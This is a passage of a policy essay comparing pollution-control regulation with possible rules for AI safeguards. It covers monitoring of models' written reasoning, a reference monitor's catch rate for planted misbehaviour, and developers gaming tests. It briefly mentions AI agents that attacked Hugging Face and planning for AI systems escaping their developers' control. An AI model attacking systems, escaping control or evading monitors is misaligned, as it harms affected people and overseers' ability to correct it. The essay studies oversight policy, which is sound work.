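Scrubber suppliers benefited from strict limits because they sold more scrubbers, but the companies that invent AI safeguards are mostly those that have to use them. Schuett and colleagues think the leading developers are best placed to invent safety methods, because they employ many of the top researchers, can give them unrestricted access to models and pay much higher salaries than other research institutions. They expect that rules prescribing particular measures would discourage this work. Anthropic (2023) similarly told a US government agency that people skilled in adversarial testing worked almost exclusively in private laboratories.

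Outsiders have still produced useful work when they had the access they needed. A University of Maryland group published a widely used method for watermarking text, and METR has built its own benchmark for monitors. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders access to models' raw reasoning, because otherwise only the developers can check the reported scores. A law requiring that access could help create specialist firms that, like the scrubber suppliers, gain when requirements tighten.

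Developers may not be the best judges of their own work, even if they are the best at inventing safety techniques. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), which draws lessons from the Industrial Revolution, notes that OpenAI's internal adversarial testing missed many capabilities that were discovered after GPT-4's release.

A rule might also favour whichever company invented the required technique. When Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the government should be able to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. *Position* (2026), which supports international technical standards, acknowledges a related concern that regulation creates barriers for new companies and strengthens established ones. The pollution cases offer little evidence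 about this danger, since power companies and carmakers could usually buy equipment from suppliers that did not compete with them, while an AI developer might have to license a safeguard from a direct rival.

### Whether laboratories would hide better methods

AI law already has the beginnings of a ratchet. The EU requires tests that reflect the state of the art, so if one developer creates a better test, regulators could come to expect it of everyone. California requires a developer to follow its own published framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise little.

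Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects disclosure to have the opposite effect. He argued in an April 2025 essay that if companies publish their safety practices, they can learn from each other and the public can see which of them behave more responsibly, which encourages a "race to the top". There is some evidence for this so far. Davies and Bearman chose five measures of how well developers can monitor a model's reasoning, and at least one of the three leading developers had reported on each measure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all disclosed that their newest models create new difficulties for monitoring.

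However, those companies disclosed bad news when it carried no legal consequences. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after reporting that its reasoning was substantially harder to monitor, and Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough to preserve monitoring. A law that blocked models below a certain score would add pressure, but it would also give developers a reason to choose easier tests or publish less.

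Because of the ratchet, fast revision also discourages invention. In the earlier pollution example, a better method was worth having only if the regulator would wait about twenty years before tightening the limit. If a regulator updated AI requirements every year in response to what developers had just achieved, an inventor in the same position would lose money. Competition reduces the problem, because a laboratory gains little by hiding a method that its rivals are likely to find anyway. If the requirement will rise regardless, the first company with the method can meet it more cheaply than the others.

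### Revision in years and models in months

EPA did not update its limits on power plants' settling ponds for 33 years. AI rules would go out of date much faster. In July 2026, Davies and Oliver Guest published the first version of what became Davies and Bearman's proposals. It measured readability by the share of a model's reasoning that counted as human language. By November, Davies and Bearman had replaced this with a score for how easily a person could follow the reasoning. They had also revised the account to allow for models whose written reasoning doesn't capture everything they do. A law based on the July version would already have required a measure that the proposals no longer recommended.

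Anthropic argued in 2025 that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods "become outdated within months" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework*, 2025). In *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, the company said it wanted standards to start as light requirements and adapt as experts agreed on best practice.

Anthropic has since written, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that transparency alone is no longer sufficient. It now wants the law to require the largest developers to test their models, hire an independent evaluator and protect their systems from theft, and it wants the government to be able to block or deter dangerous releases. But the published summary does not prescribe particular tests or safeguards. Anthropic's position has changed much more on how much power regulators need than on whether they should choose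 the techniques.

Vague rules have drawbacks too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a choice between revising a standard as fast as the technology changes and referring to "best practices", which gives users and auditors little guidance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that existing rules give auditors few substantive standards to check a company against, since most only require the company to have some kind of safety policy.

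The methane rule suggests that regulators can reduce the delay by separating the target from the method. EPA could approve new methods within months because it had already settled what a method must achieve. Changing the target took far longer. AI regulators may also need to revise the target, as the change in the readability measure shows, so separating the two would shorten the delay but not remove it.

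### Whether a mandate could create a field

Technology-based standards can also prompt work that nobody was doing. Patents for sulphur control began to rise sharply only around 1970, when Congress created national standards, although the federal government had already funded research for years.

The scrubber record suggests that research money produces more inventions when companies also expect to need them. This weakens the case for relying on research funding alone, the usual recommendation for interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model. In 2023 Anthropic asked the government to fund this research without yet requiring developers to build fully interpretable systems, though it did ask for compulsory adversarial testing by outsiders before release. Amodei's 2025 essay still favoured light-touch transparency laws.

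AI developers, however, built classifiers, watermarks and monitors before any law required them, so a mandate for those techniques would create less new work than the 1970 Act did. A requirement might do more in neglected areas, such as planning for AI systems that escape their developers' control. Anthropic says society's plans for that threat are less developed than those for biological and cyber attacks.

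The form of the rule also matters. The limits that started the scrubber industry let companies choose their method. The 1979 rule in practice removed that choice and ended most work on coal cleaning. This history supports requiring a result rather than naming the first device that seems to work.

To encourage innovation, a standard also has to look achievable to the companies it covers. Carmakers at first responded to California's zero-emission rule mostly by lobbying against it, because they could not see how to sell battery cars at a reasonable price. AI developers would probably respond the same way today to a law that required them to prove a model safe by examining its internal workings.

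### Slower invention or no control

A badly designed standard for sulphur dioxide mainly wasted money and some years of possible improvement, but a serious AI accident might be impossible to undo. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that rules built into the technology can be appropriate when the aim is to make something impossible, not just illegal, especially if compensation afterwards would be inadequate. It compares the most general AI systems with nuclear power, which has highly specific safety rules.

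Suppose developers' current methods carry a 1% chance of disaster each year. A law could require a safeguard that immediately cuts this to 0.5%, but nobody would then improve on it. Without the law, developers would eventually find a method that cuts the chance to 0.2%. Over ten years, the total risk under the law would be about 5%. Having no law would be safer only if developers found the better method within about four years.

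But this assumes the required safeguard keeps working. If it stopped working after two years and the law still barred developers from using anything better, the total risk would be about 9%. Leaving developers alone would then be safer even if the better method took more than eight years to arrive. How long the safeguard lasts therefore matters at least as much as the stakes. Written reasoning has already become less reliable as a safeguard.

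High stakes give the strongest support to rules that make companies use techniques they already have. OpenAI has said that its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if the monitoring had been running at the time. Pollution standards were fairly good at getting companies to use existing technology. New plants adopted scrubbers and recirculating cooling systems in large numbers once the law expected them.

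Sometimes the aim is to lock in a practice, such as having models reason in readable text. Delaney and colleagues think developers might abandon readable reasoning because each fears that its competitors will do so first, although all of them might be better off keeping it. They consider voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements as ways to prevent this. According to Davies and Bearman, Shah and Dragan suggest regulation as a possible way to preserve transparent designs, and would require developers to show that any move away from written reasoning does not make their models harder to monitor.

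Such a rule would deliberately hold back a cheaper technology, as a limit on lead in petrol did, but its benefit is less certain. The co-author who asked for a lower monitorability tax thinks readable reasoning is probably still worth preserving, but sees a real risk of backfire and considers the policy a less clear win than when the project began.

### Equivalence clauses

A law that names a technique can let developers use another that works equally well. Environmental rules show that whether anyone uses such a clause depends on its wording. Companies rarely used the waivers of the 1970s, but the methane rule, which stated its target in advance, drew many more successful applications.

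An AI version would need to state what counts as equivalent, such as catching the same share of planted attacks. It should not copy the methane rule's treatment of updates, under which a significant change to an approved algorithm can start a new review of up to 270 days, because developers change their safeguards far more often than that. It would be better to let a developer switch safeguards as soon as it has notified the regulator and filed its test results, and to let the regulator reverse the switch if the results do not hold up.

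Switching to a new method immediately is riskier for AI safeguards than for methane leak detection. An operator whose new leak detector fails can go back to a camera, but if a new safeguard fails, the released model may already have done harm. For safeguards against the most serious misuse, the developer could run the old method alongside the new one during a short trial. That would cost money, and a long trial would repeat the mistake EPA made when it let refineries use infrared cameras but still required the yearly check with the old probe.

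### Review and expiry dates

A duty to review rules is weak protection against outdated rules. The Clean Water Act requires EPA to review its limits every year, yet many went decades without revision. Lawfare has criticised state AI laws that lack sunset clauses, which end a law on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. It also quotes Amodei's warning that it is "very easy to set rules about the wrong things" when a technology is advancing quickly.

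An expiry date puts the burden on the regulator to justify keeping the rule. But if the whole rule lapses because an agency is short of staff or a legislature can't agree, developers may have no duty at all. A law could instead let only the named technique expire and keep the duty to achieve the result. One reason to do so is what Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock call the "governance misspecification problem". Rules often rely on a proxy for what lawmakers care about, and unforeseen technical change can make the proxy useless or harmful, according to the abstract on LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*.

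Setting standards in advance can also limit the ratchet. The paper-mill programme published its stricter tiers ahead of time and did not change them when a mill did well. A regulator could similarly set the required catch rate for an AI monitor several years ahead, so that a developer's success would not raise its own target. The schedule could turn out too easy or too hard, as several emissions caps did, so lawmakers would have to choose between accurate targets and predictable ones.

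### A reference technique with a measured result

The rule on nitrogen oxides combined a reference technology with a numerical limit. Any company could buy the standard burners and expect to comply, but some found that modifying their old burners cost much less. An AI rule could work the same way. A standards body would publish a reference monitor and the share of planted misbehaviour it catches, and developers could use that monitor or match its catch rate another way.

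This would help small developers most, since they could comply without a research team. It would also give courts and auditors something definite to check. But companies tend to stop improving once they reach the required number, as many power plants did at 90% removal. Paper mills that accepted stricter limits got more time to comply. An AI regulator could similarly offer fewer inspections or faster approval to developers that do much better than required.

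Developers could also learn to pass the test without improving safety. Davies and Bearman specify what developers should report but let them choose the test, partly to make this harder. They also use several measures, so a company that games one may do poorly on another. But letting companies choose their own tests makes results hard to compare, and Davies and Bearman acknowledge that this is already a problem. A regulator that sets a binding numerical standard would probably need its own tests, and would have to keep some of them secret and replace them often.

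### Public testing facilities

In the 1970s, EPA paid for test scrubbers, which gave power companies and suppliers evidence about the equipment that neither had much reason to gather alone. The methane rule left testing to applicants, which worked for companies that already had sensors to sell but did little to help an inventor with a prototype.

Independent AI testers need support even more, because one investigation can use hundreds of thousands of dollars of computing, some of which the company under investigation currently provides. Delaney and colleagues want governments to set up ways now to verify claims about readable reasoning, in case they later adopt policies on it. Anthropic wants government and industry to ensure that independent evaluators have funding and enough access to the models. A public facility would also give regulators practical experience with the techniques before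 they wrote any of them into a rule.

Money for testing does not guarantee invention. In the scrubber case, the laws explained far more of the variation in patents than public research spending did. A facility would also hold unreleased models and attack methods, so a theft could do serious harm. If a government can afford only a small facility, the scrubber history suggests that it should test the techniques that a coming rule is likely to depend on.
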